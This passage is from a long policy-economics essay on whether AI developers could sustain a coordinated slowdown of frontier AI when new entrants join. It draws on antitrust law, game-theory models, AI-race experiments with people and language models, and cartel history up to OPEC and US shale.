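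Karpf objects mainly to the plan for outside evaluators. Amodei compared them with bank supervisors, and Karpf replies that banks have supervisors only because the government requires it. He doubts that evaluators could stay independent while working beside Anthropic employees who earn several times as much, since many would apply for jobs there. He thinks they would be more like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. Karpf wants public enforcement, and cites the former competition regulator Lina Khan, who argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could already do much more. His objection therefore supports binding law and gives no reason to hope that a newcomer will break the slowdown.

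### Replies to the capture story

In an August post, Amodei called it "a false choice" to say that AI must be either concentrated through regulation or distributed widely. He told his critics that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors, often by exempting firms with little revenue or low training costs.

The exemptions address Miller's worry about a ten-person startup well, but they help less with a company about to reach the frontier, which would suddenly face the full cost. If compliance cost $50 million a year, an incumbent with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1 percent of it, while a newcomer with revenue of $500 million would spend 10 percent. Kahn replies to Sacks that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. But restaurants are cheap to open, so they are weak evidence about an industry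 in which entry already costs billions.

The economist Alex Tabarrok objects that the capture story does not fit a pause. A company that has captured its regulator would want to keep advancing while the rules held others back. A pause stops the leader too, and gives followers time to catch up.

This reply is strong against the charge of capture but weaker against the charge of running a cartel, because cartel members restrict their own output on purpose. A joint slowdown might be profitable even if AI were perfectly safe, since each company could spend less on training and charge more for its existing models.

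The base example, in which joint pacing earns 10 and joint racing 6, shows how the two motives can mix. Suppose that *c* of the difference comes from lower spending and higher prices, and the rest from avoiding accidents. If AI posed no danger, joint racing would earn 10 − *c*, and pacing would require a discount factor of

δ ≥ 6/(6 + *c*).

If the whole difference is commercial, the threshold is still 0.6, so the companies would hold back just as readily without any danger. If *c* is 1, they need a discount factor of 0.86. If *c* is 0, only the danger can explain their restraint. Nobody outside the companies knows *c*, but it is unlikely to be 0 when losses are as large as OpenAI's.

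### Agreements and parallel conduct in American law

Liability under Section 1 of the Sherman Act depends on whether competitors agreed, so a court does not need to settle their motive. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), several film distributors had each refused to supply a suburban Baltimore cinema with newly released films. The Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour alone was not an offence.

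*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) deals even more directly with entry. Customers alleged that regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories and to obstruct newcomers. The Court rejected the complaint because each company had its own reasons to act as it did, and the complaint described parallel conduct without facts that plausibly suggested an agreement. By the same reasoning, a complaint that showed only tacit restraint among AI developers would fail.

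Public appeals make the boundary less clear. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked them to restrict cheap later showings. They did so. The Court found a conspiracy without direct evidence that the distributors had spoken to each other, because each knew that the plan depended on the others and took part anyway. Amodei's essay asking every leading AI company to slow down somewhat resembles that letter, although he made it public and asked the government to help.

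*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a proposed class action that four subscribers filed in California on 18 September. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and his rivals replied, and that a slower pace reduces the value of the services they pay for. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for rules.

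Only Altman's reply contained a specific commitment, and it did not limit speed, which makes the plaintiffs' case harder. Google, OpenAI and Musk's company had also signed the letter defending open-weight models, which would be odd for a cartel, though signing required almost nothing of them.

An explicit pact would be far riskier legally for the companies. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts usually condemn agreements to limit output without hearing a justification. He examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a safety test, and others then pause work on similar models. The legal risk is low if each developer decides for itself, higher if each signs a separate contract with a common auditor, and highest if they all sign a formal agreement. Commitments, notifications, checks and penalties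 would make the pause more effective, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

A safety defence might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about a catastrophe that would mostly harm outsiders, but companies that lost could owe three times the damage they caused.

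The law therefore pushes incumbents towards tacit restraint, the kind that works worst when new developers enter. Unlike tacit restraint, an explicit pact could set out in advance which safety standards a newcomer must meet, when it may join and who responds if it races.

Antitrust law also limits what incumbents may do to an entrant. If they jointly refused to supply it, they could be committing an illegal boycott. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have avoided even discussing how to counter distillation. An incumbent acting alone has more freedom and can generally cut its prices to fend off an entrant, unless it sells below cost and can expect to recover the losses later. The Supreme Court set that test in *Brooke Group* (1993).

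Antitrust law also offers little protection against capture. In a 1961 case, truckers sued railroads that had campaigned for laws to hold back the trucking business. The Supreme Court ruled that the Sherman Act does not cover attempts to influence legislation, even when the purpose is to hurt a competitor. AI incumbents can therefore lobby for a law that would keep newcomers out, but agreeing among themselves to slow down could cost them billions.

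### The European position

European Union competition law is broader than the Sherman Act in one respect. Article 101 applies to "concerted practices" as well as agreements, and its examples of prohibited conduct include limiting technical development. Companies may still adapt to what they see their rivals doing. In the *Wood Pulp* judgment of 1993, the Court of Justice held that parallel conduct proves coordination only if nothing else plausibly explains it.

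A pact about technology can be a cartel in Europe even if it doesn't involve prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the arrangement. The harm from a pact among AI developers would be less obvious, because they would be holding back a technology that might endanger the public, whereas the carmakers held back one that protects it.

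Article 101 allows an agreement that promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves some competition in place. A safety pact might qualify, but no court has tested this for AI. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the EU's view that research cooperation helps most when companies contribute complementary skills. This reasoning supports joint safety research much more than a joint slowdown. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) points out that cooperation could make AI safer, but competition law exists to protect rivalry.

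### The fight over an exemption

In September Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for one before starting the work. The response in Washington was mostly hostile. Republican senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that sought regulation and an exemption at once. By October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

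In August, Ferguson described competition between developers of language models as "pretty ferocious" and saw greater risks in chips, power and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If he was right, the developers were not yet a cartel, though he spoke before the September proposals.

Some members of Congress were more sympathetic. On 23 July, two senators and two representatives introduced a bipartisan bill to protect developers that coordinate delays to deal with serious security risks. According to an article in Just Security, companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay and prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks. Companies that also saved money by slowing down might struggle to prove this. The article comes from people who had drafted a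 similar proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported another attempt to create protection.

Almost none of the antitrust specialists who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) wanted Congress to write a special exemption, but many thought guidance from the agencies would help. One recalled a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the contributors and did not name them, so their answers are informed opinions, not a representative survey. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver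 suggests.

But guidance would not bind private plaintiffs or state governments. Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop at set capability thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao reject the exemption as "a ruse", but they too propose a way to structure safety talks until the federal government acts.

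### Telling a safety slowdown from a cartel

Because companies can have both motives at once, the design of a slowdown is better evidence of why they want it than their explanations are. A ceiling on capability stops the leaders first and lets others catch up. Requiring every developer to halve its speed would keep the followers as far behind as before, which suits the leaders better. A licence with a high fixed cost burdens newcomers most. Amodei's November plan contains elements of all three, so its effect on competition would depend heavily on the details.

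Prices can also help distinguish a cartel from a safety slowdown. A cartel sells less and charges more, whereas a safety slowdown limits what new models can do but still lets companies sell as much access to their existing models as customers want. If the price of a given level of capability kept falling, that would weaken the case that the companies were acting as a cartel. A price rise would be harder to interpret, because a company that had been selling at a loss might only be trying to cover its costs.

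Entrants can keep prices down without advancing the frontier. Kimi K3 is months behind the best models, but it still limits what an incumbent can charge for a model of similar quality. This part of the critics' remedy is compatible with pacing, as long as the entrant stays below the frontier and its model isn't too easy to misuse.

Outside checks make a safety slowdown more reliable, but they also help a cartel catch members that cheat, so it matters who receives the results. If evaluators report to the public or a regulator, outsiders can judge whether the danger justified the delay. Evaluators who reported only to the companies would be as useful to a cartel as to a safety slowdown.

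A safety arrangement should also be open to newcomers on equal terms, so that any developer that met the common standards could advance to the common ceiling. A cartel might offer a newcomer a small quota or none. The Frontier Model Forum has no startups among its members, though its purpose is to share information, not to set a pace. The July bill would protect smaller developers as well as large ones. Openness adds risk, because each newcomer at the ceiling is one more developer that might breach it, but a newcomer that had joined on equal terms would also have something to lose if the arrangement collapsed.

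## Whether entrants have a future to lose

Pessimists about entry expect newcomers to race because they have little to protect. Those who argue from shared danger expect newcomers to hold back because a disaster would destroy their future profits. Which view is right depends on the entrant. Calling entrants "short-run players" obscures this because the label can refer to a short life, an urgent need for money, or a single irreversible act. Any one of these can apply to a developer without the others, and each needs a different response.

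### What makes an entrant hard to deter

A short-lived developer may be gone before the incumbents respond. But many startups are sold, and the buyer then faces the incumbents' response. Suppose the founders of a company that is already level with the incumbents plan to sell it next round to a buyer with a discount factor of 0.9. If the industry is still pacing, the company will earn 10 a round and is worth 100. If the founders have started a race, it will earn 6 a round and is worth 60. Racing before the sale gains them an extra 6 now but lowers the sale price by 40, so they should hold back unless they value next round's money at less than 15 percent of today's.

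This works only if the buyer finds out about the breach before paying, and only for a company that has caught up. A startup far behind the frontier that earns 1 a round is worth 10 to the same buyer, and 60 if it races and catches up. The prospect of a sale makes its founders care about the company's future, but that future looks better if they race.

An urgent need for money can make even a patient company race. Suppose a company will close unless it earns 12 this round. If everyone paces, it earns 10 and closes. If it races, it earns 16 now and 6 in every later round, which is worth 70 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 130 at 0.95. Those totals include the incumbents' punishment, so the more the company values its future, the more it gains by racing. A loan of 2 would be far more effective at preventing this than a threat, because the company could then survive while pacing, which is worth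 about 100 at a discount factor of 0.9. Incumbents can be short of money too, as OpenAI's losses suggest.

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of an irreversible act. A temporary punishment can get a racing developer to slow down again, but it cannot bring back published copies, and people who never took part in the incumbents' restraint can keep developing them. The incumbents can try to deter publication by threatening the publisher's future income, but once the weights are published, punishment can only discourage the next release.

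A slowdown also keeps a published model competitive for longer. A model released six months behind the frontier will be 18 months behind a year later at the frontier's usual pace, but only 12 months behind if the incumbents halve their speed. While it remains competitive, it could take customers from the incumbents in every round. In the earlier example, a loss of 2 a round raised the discount factor they need to sustain restraint from 0.6 to 0.8.

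The hardest case would be a startup that published its best model just before it closed. It would have no later income to threaten, and nobody could reverse the publication.

### Four kinds of entrant

| Entrant | Short life | Urgent need for money | Act it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | often, through failure or sale | often, but not if investors have funded it for years | only if it publishes weights |
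| Open-weight project | varies; a company may publish one model after another | varies, since it gives the model away | every release |
| Large company entering late | no | seldom | only if it publishes weights |
| Government whose leaders change | the leader's time in office may be short, but the state lasts | seldom | seldom, since it can usually halt a programme |

None of these groups consists entirely of short-run players. Moonshot has published several generations of Kimi models, so it is a repeat player, although it cannot reverse any release. It has future releases to protect, and others have some influence over Chinese developers through their access to chips and American models. A group of volunteers that publishes one model and disbands has nothing comparable to lose.

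Large companies that enter late, such as Meta and Amazon, have long futures and plenty of money, but most of their future income doesn't depend on AI models. If the incumbents responded to Meta by racing, Meta would still have its advertising business. A long-run player can therefore be nearly as hard to deter as a short-run one if the punishment affects only a small part of its income.

Whether a government's leader would face the consequences of a breach depends largely on how long the slowdown is meant to last. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, which fits within a single term of an American president. A newly elected leader would probably still be in office when other countries responded to a breach. A leader who was in the last year of a final term, or who expected to lose the next election, might not be.

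### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

xAI did not turn out to be short-lived. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. AISafety.info's *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that Musk had just founded xAI at the time but had not announced it. He was therefore calling for a pause while preparing to enter the race.

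SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, later acquired xAI. By July 2026 SpaceX had listed its shares, so xAI had gone from an unannounced startup to part of a public company in a little over three years. The AI business, now called SpaceXAI, was still releasing models, and *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covered its Grok 4.5 that month.

Musk's support in September for Amodei's call to slow AI development, reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026), doesn't show whether SpaceXAI would hold back after catching up. Musk had a competitive reason to want a pause, since a follower gains time when the leader slows down. *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that he conceded in July that no company had released a model as good as Anthropic's. His support also may not reflect the caution of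 an entrant that now had something to lose, because he had already wanted a pause in 2023, when xAI had nothing to lose.

Going public gave outsiders a new way to put pressure on the company. Before the share sale, former OpenAI employees and several AI safety groups warned investors about xAI's safety record, according to WIRED's *Former OpenAI Staffers Warn That xAI's Poor Safety Record Could Complicate SpaceX's IPO*. An unknown startup has no public share price for such warnings to affect. However, SpaceX completed its listing, and investors were also buying a rocket business, so a poor safety record may have had little effect on the price.

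Safe Superintelligence (SSI) shows that a company with no revenue can still have a long horizon. *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (Hetzner, 2024) recounts how Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, nearly brought down its chief executive. He launched SSI in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. Investors valued it at $5 billion that September. By February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, it was raising more money at a valuation of over $30 billion.

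Investors who pay such a price for a company without revenue are paying entirely for its future. SSI had raised $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), so it did not urgently need money and was not obviously going to fail before that future arrived.

SSI would still be difficult to deter. It had no product, so incumbents could not hurt it by cutting their prices, and its valuation made sense only if it eventually neared or passed the frontier. On 27 July 2026 SSI announced that an investment by the chipmaker Nvidia would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months. The company wrote that "our research is worth scaling" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). The July letter on pacing came out the next day, and Willison lists Sutskever among the signatories.

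Sutskever's signature and SSI's expansion are compatible for now. The signatories asked only for tools that would make a later slowdown possible, and a developer behind the frontier can grow quickly without advancing it. SSI could benefit if the leaders held back, because it would have more time to catch up. That gives it a reason not to provoke them early, but only until it catches up. Sutskever's signature does not show what SSI would do after that.

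### When an entrant becomes an incumbent

A developer has more to lose from a race once it has succeeded. A startup that earns 1 a round gains from a race that leaves everybody with 6. If it catches up and the industry returns to pacing, it earns 10 and would then lose by starting a race. Anthropic has followed much of this path. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and five years later it was a leading developer whose chief executive wanted to pace the frontier. However, Meta also reached the frontier and still rejected a coordinated slowdown, so success does not reliably make a developer want restraint.

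If entrants did show restraint after catching up, the original incumbents could sustain their own restraint despite much more entry. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance in each round that a strong entrant appears. If its arrival ends restraint for good, the incumbents need a discount factor of at least 0.75 to keep pacing before it comes. If the entrant races for one round and then joins them in pacing, they need only 0.65. An incumbent with a discount factor of 0.7 would therefore race in the first case and hold back in the second.

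The lower figure is optimistic because it assumes that the incumbents earn as much after making room for the newcomer as they did before, and that restraint is no harder in a larger group. In the pricing model of Ivaldi and colleagues, however, restraint is harder in a larger group. Every successful entrant also leaves room for another, so the frontier would advance at racing speed for a while after each arrival.

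The transition may be the hardest part. The incumbents would have to let a newcomer catch up without treating its progress as a breach of the tacit restraint, and the newcomer would have to stop racing when it was doing best. A newcomer that expected the incumbents to race anyway would have no reason to stop.

### Investors with stakes in several laboratories

A startup's founders may leave within a few years while its investors remain in the industry. An investor with an equal stake in both incumbents from the base example would care about their combined earnings, which are 20 if both pace, 18 if only one races and 12 if both race. That investor would want both companies to pace even in a single round with no threat of punishment.

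An investor might restrain an entrant for the same reason. If a startup races, catches up and sets off a general race, its earnings rise from 1 to 6, but the two incumbents together lose 8. An investor with equal stakes in all three would lose overall. An investor would gain only if its stake in the startup were more than 1.6 times its stake in each incumbent.

Microsoft and Amazon come closest to this position. Siegler (2026) points out in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that each is a large investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The chief executives of both have said they are comfortable with other companies leading at the frontier, and each company also has a team working on its own advanced models. If Amazon started a race by reaching the frontier, the damage to its investments would offset part of its gain. Siegler adds that it is easy to be relaxed about the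 frontier when you aren't there, so the executives' remarks may be a poor guide to what either company would do if it caught up.

Investors do not necessarily control the companies they hold stakes in. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, do not decide when Anthropic or OpenAI trains a model. If a shared investor did tell competitors to slow down together, that instruction could give antitrust plaintiffs the evidence of an agreement they need.

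Venture capital firms have weaker reasons to protect restraint. Their funds usually have to return money within about a decade, and most of their profit comes from a few very successful companies. A firm with a large stake in one startup and none in the incumbents would gain if that startup succeeded. SSI's backers include Andreessen Horowitz, according to OODA Loop. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen warned in 2023 against a cartel of AI companies, so the firm is unlikely to protect a joint slowdown.

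Nvidia has stakes in several developers and good reason to think about the long term. Its venture arm has also backed Reflection AI, another startup, The Decoder reports. But Nvidia makes its money by selling chips, and SSI's tenfold expansion will need many of them. A race that lowers the developers' profits could therefore raise Nvidia's. An investor can care about the long term and still prefer a race, because its preference depends on how the rest of its income changes when the developers speed up.

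### Organisations that outlive their members

Companies and governments outlast the people who run them. If those people care only about their own time in office, an organisation might behave like a series of short-run players even though it never closes. Jacques Crémer's *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (1986) explains why this need not happen.

In a hypothetical laboratory, ten senior researchers each serve for ten years, and one retires every year. Each year, a researcher can do some safety work that takes effort worth 4 and benefits all ten researchers by 1 each. Nobody would do it for a single year, because the researcher doing the work gets back only 1.

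Suppose, however, that every researcher works except the one about to retire, and that they all stop for good if anyone else shirks. Those who work get 9 a year in benefits, less 4 for their effort, which leaves 5. In the final year a researcher gets the 9 without working. A researcher who shirks in the ninth year gains 3 at once but loses the 9 due in the tenth. Younger researchers have more years of cooperation to lose. At any discount factor of at least 0.375, all nine researchers who have not reached their final year keep working.

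The arrangement depends on people leaving at different times. If all ten researchers retired together, cooperation would unravel backwards from their final year, as it does in any game with a known last round. If one retires each year, the group as a whole never reaches a last year, even though somebody is always about to leave.

Michihiro Kandori extended the idea in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (1992), which proves a folk theorem for players with limited lives. If players live and overlap for long enough, successive generations can sustain almost any outcome that permanent, patient players could. Later players have to know how earlier ones behaved in order to reward or punish them for it.

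Neither paper is about AI, but the theory fits a company when its leaders leave one at a time and still depend on the company afterwards. A departing executive who keeps shares loses money if successors or rivals respond to a breach. Staff who hope to work elsewhere in the industry may also want to protect their reputations. The theory fits poorly when a startup's few founders all intend to leave after a sale, unless the buyer checks what they have done.

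People who leave a leading developer can also become entrants. After Sutskever left OpenAI and launched SSI, people at OpenAI could no longer punish or reward him as a colleague.

The theory fits a state when officials serve under several leaders, or when a departing leader cares what happens to their party afterwards. If other countries would punish the next government for a breach, the party has a reason to restrain its leader. A president in a final term who does not care about the party's future would not feel this pressure. The theory also fails after a revolution, or after an election that brings in a government determined to undo whatever its predecessor did.

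Tacit restraint is particularly hard to pass on because nobody has written it down. A new leader can read a treaty but may not know that rivals have been holding back, or what they would regard as a breach. Even a well-run succession does not guarantee restraint, because members who reward and punish one another could also sustain a culture of racing. Ordinary repeated games likewise have equilibria in which everyone races.

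### How people behave when they fall behind

All these arguments assume that people respond sensibly to what they stand to lose. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested part of this assumption in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them to play rival companies developing a technology.

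In each round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. If they chose the same option, each received 2 for Unsafe or 1 for Safe. If they chose differently, the player who chose Unsafe received 2.4 and the other received 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100, and tied players got 50 each.

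A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose all the money. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a cap of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent chance of a setback. The loser faced no such risk, so a player who was behind had little to fear from choosing Unsafe unless they caught up.

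People chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time under the 10 percent cap and 56 percent under each of the 60 and 90 percent caps. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no significant difference. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

The other findings come from unplanned analyses. The best predictor of a player's choice was what the opponent had just done. For a player who had chosen Safe in the last round, the odds of switching to Unsafe were over 80 percent higher if the opponent had chosen Unsafe. This resembles a trigger strategy, although players didn't follow it strictly.

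The effect of falling behind was less consistent than the paper's title suggests. The situation most like that of a newcomer facing restrained incumbents came after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. In that situation, each step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. But this result was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left the player's first choice out of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely than those behind to choose it again. The experiment therefore gives some support to the fear that followers take more risks, but not enough to treat it as a rule.

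### Language models and larger races

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, again including Domingos and Han, repeated the race with language models as the players in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time. Each model also showed a narrower range of behaviour than people did.

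It isn't clear that these choices reflect an understanding of the race. The researchers gave a comprehension test to a small model that was not among the seven in the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent of the time. The choices also depended on how the prompt described the company's executive. Changing the executive from the most cautious to the most risk-loving type raised the share of unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

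Pham and colleagues also ran races with more than two companies, using two of the models.

| Companies in the race | Unsafe choices, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices, GPT-5.4-nano | Round payoff if all are safe | Round payoff if all are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 27% | 87% | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 22% | 84% | −0.2 | 0.8 |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as the number of companies grew. The last two columns, which follow from the rules, show why the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the number of companies alone. The companies share a market of fixed size, but safety costs each of them the same amount however many there are, so five safe companies lose money in every round. Real entrants might also reduce profits this way, but the experiment can't separate that from the effect of having more rivals. There were also only ten races for each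 combination of model, risk cap and number of companies.

With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, choosing Unsafe 33 percent of the time in last place and 20 percent in the lead. With a risk-loving executive, the pattern reversed, to 50 percent in last place and 63 percent in the lead. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because companies that often choose Unsafe are more likely to be leading. The same problem affects any attempt to infer how position changes risk-taking among real developers, since a company's position partly reflects the risks it has already taken.

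Neither experiment includes real entry. All players start level in the first round, their number stays fixed, and they face the same uncertain ending. So no player joins late against rivals who have learned to trust each other, or knows that they will leave before the others can respond. The setback also affects only the player who suffers it, so the experiments don't test whether a shared disaster would restrain a newcomer. A closer test would let two players settle into safe play before adding a third with no progress, and would tell some newcomers that they would stay for one round and others that they would stay to the end.

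## What newcomers did to restraint in cartels, fisheries and nuclear trade

In the laboratory races every player started from the same position, but in real industries players have often joined after others were established. Companies have entered markets that cartels controlled, and fleets have entered fisheries that other countries were trying to rebuild. States have built nuclear weapons after the established suppliers tightened their controls. Most of this earlier restraint rested on explicit agreements, some between governments, so tacit restraint among AI developers would probably be more fragile.

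### How cartels end

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) compares large samples of cartels to detailed histories of 19 industries, from beer to railways, that had produced 50 cartels. It leaves out tacit collusion and state-run cartels.

In the large samples, cartels lasted between 3.7 and 10 years on average. In the industry histories, the median was six years, but a few cartels that survived for decades raised the mean to 14. Among 42 international cartels prosecuted in the 1990s, many lasted only one year and about twice as many lasted four to six. A typical cartel lasted longer than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for, but many did not.

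In the industry histories, entry was the main cause of breakdown in just over a third of the cartels, while cheating ended fewer than a tenth. This supports the pessimists about entry, but the larger samples assembled by Eckbo, Griffin and Suslow support the opposite view.

| Evidence | Cartels | Ended by cheating or disagreement | Ended by entry or substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eckbo, first sample | 23 | 44% | 26% |
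| Eckbo, second sample | 29 | 59% | 41% |
| Griffin | 54 | 33% | 33% |
| Suslow | 71 | 24% | 16% |
| Industry histories | 50 | about a third | just over a third |

Much of the conflict comes from how the studies classify cartel breakups. The large-sample studies group cheating with quarrels over market shares, which the histories list separately as bargaining problems. Bargaining problems ended about a quarter of the cartels in the histories, so adding them to cheating gives roughly the same share as entry. Some of those quarrels also began with a newcomer. If a cartel invited an entrant to join and then broke up because nobody could agree on new shares, Levenstein and Suslow counted the failure as a bargaining problem.

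An average life of five years implies roughly a 20 percent chance of collapse in any given year. If entry causes a third of collapses, the yearly chance of collapse from entry is about 7 percent. In the earlier example, incumbents with a discount factor of 0.9 could tolerate a one-in-three chance of entry, so entry at the rate cartels faced would not make them race before a newcomer arrived. But cartels tend to form where entry is slow or expensive, so this rate comes from industries that were already hard to enter. Levenstein and Suslow also note that entry becomes more likely as a cartel ages and outsiders have more time to respond to its prices.

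The bromine, potash and diamond cartels took in newcomers without losing control of prices. Shipping cartels admitted some newcomers and fought others. In one study of 47 attempts to enter, a typical price war lasted about three months and halved prices on the routes the entrant served. These wars succeeded against small and financially weak entrants. In the nineteenth century, American salt producers tried many ways to restrict output and keep outsiders away, but each attempt collapsed within a year or two because entry was too easy.

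Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, found that changes in firms' own discount rates affected how long their cartels lasted, as repeated-game theory predicts. However, cartels that retaliated against suspected cheating were more likely to fall apart, though retaliation may have been as much a sign that a cartel was already weak as a cause of its collapse. Cartels that had planned how to handle changes in demand lasted longer. Developers relying on tacit restraint would find it hard to make a similar plan for a newcomer.

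### OPEC and American shale

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) supports oil prices by having its members produce less than they could. Its most serious new competitor in recent years was the American shale industry, which fractures rock to release oil. By one measure, shale output almost doubled between 2012 and 2014, to about 4.25 million barrels a day.

*OPEC vs US shale* (Behar and Ritz, 2017) models OPEC's choice between accommodating shale companies and squeezing them out. In one example, demand for oil is 250 minus the price, OPEC produces at no cost, and shale companies need a price of 50. If shale companies can produce *K* units and OPEC accommodates them, it does best by charging 125 − *K*/2 and selling 125 − *K*/2 units. If it squeezes them out, it cuts the price to 50 and sells 200 units.

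| Shale capacity | OPEC's profit if it accommodates | OPEC's profit if it squeezes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,625 | 10,000 |
| 30 | 12,100 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 70 | 8,100 | 10,000 |

OPEC tolerates shale up to a capacity of 50 and fights it beyond that. When OPEC switches, the price falls suddenly from 100 to 50. But fighting is less profitable against a newcomer with lower costs. If shale companies needed a price of only 25, OPEC would earn 5,625 by driving them out, and it would do better to accommodate them until their capacity reached 100.

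On 27 November 2014, when oil prices were already falling, OPEC kept production at 30 million barrels a day, although its weaker members wanted a cut (DW, *OPEC leaves oil output stable*, 2014). According to Maritime Professional's *Naimi Declares Price War on U.S. Shale Oil* (2014), the Saudi oil minister persuaded the others by arguing that low prices would undermine American producers. Venezuela, Iran and Algeria had wanted less output but were unwilling to make large cuts themselves.

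OPEC members' net revenue from oil exports then fell by 46 percent, from $753 billion in 2014 to $404 billion in 2015, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *OPEC members' net oil export revenue in 2015 drops to lowest level* (2016). Stocker, Baffes and colleagues at the World Bank attribute the collapse in prices mainly to supply, especially the growing efficiency of shale producers, and partly to weaker demand, so the November decision did not cause all of this loss. Behar and Ritz add that the fall in revenue does not prove the strategy was a mistake, since OPEC might have earned even less by cutting output and leaving shale to grow.

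The squeeze reduced shale output somewhat, to 16 percent below its early 2015 peak by late 2016. But the companies concentrated on their best wells and found cheaper ways to drill. Their average break-even price at the well fell from $75 a barrel in 2014 to about $40, which made them much harder to squeeze out.

In late 2016 OPEC changed course and agreed to cut production by 1.2 million barrels a day. On 10 December, Russia and ten other countries outside OPEC promised to cut another 558,000. OPEC's *Declaration of Cooperation* (2018) records these commitments and the committee that the countries set up to monitor them. The wider group became known as OPEC+.

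OPEC had persuaded more countries to restrain output, but the newcomer, US shale, remained outside the agreement. Russia and most of the other countries that joined were established producers, while shale belonged to many private companies that could not lawfully join an output cartel. American crude production rose from about 8.5 million barrels a day in 2014 to a record 13.6 million in 2025. By then the United States had been the world's largest crude producer for eight years, according to EIA's *The United States produced more crude oil than any other country* (2026). The National (2026) reported that OPEC+'s share of world crude fell from about 53 percent in 2016 to 46 percent.

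OPEC+ also lost an important member, the United Arab Emirates, on 1 May 2026. Without it, the group's 2025 share of crude oil production would have been about 42 percent, according to EIA's *UAE’s exit from OPEC+ reduced the group’s share of crude oil production* (2026). The country had invested $150 billion in expanding its capacity and wanted a larger quota (Enerdata, 2026). The war with Iran had already disrupted the region's exports, so shale is only part of the background to the exit. By late November Iraq was also negotiating for a higher ceiling, according to Associated Press' *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targets* (2026). An incumbent that must leave expensive new capacity idle can be as impatient with restraint as a newcomer.

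### The new member problem in fisheries

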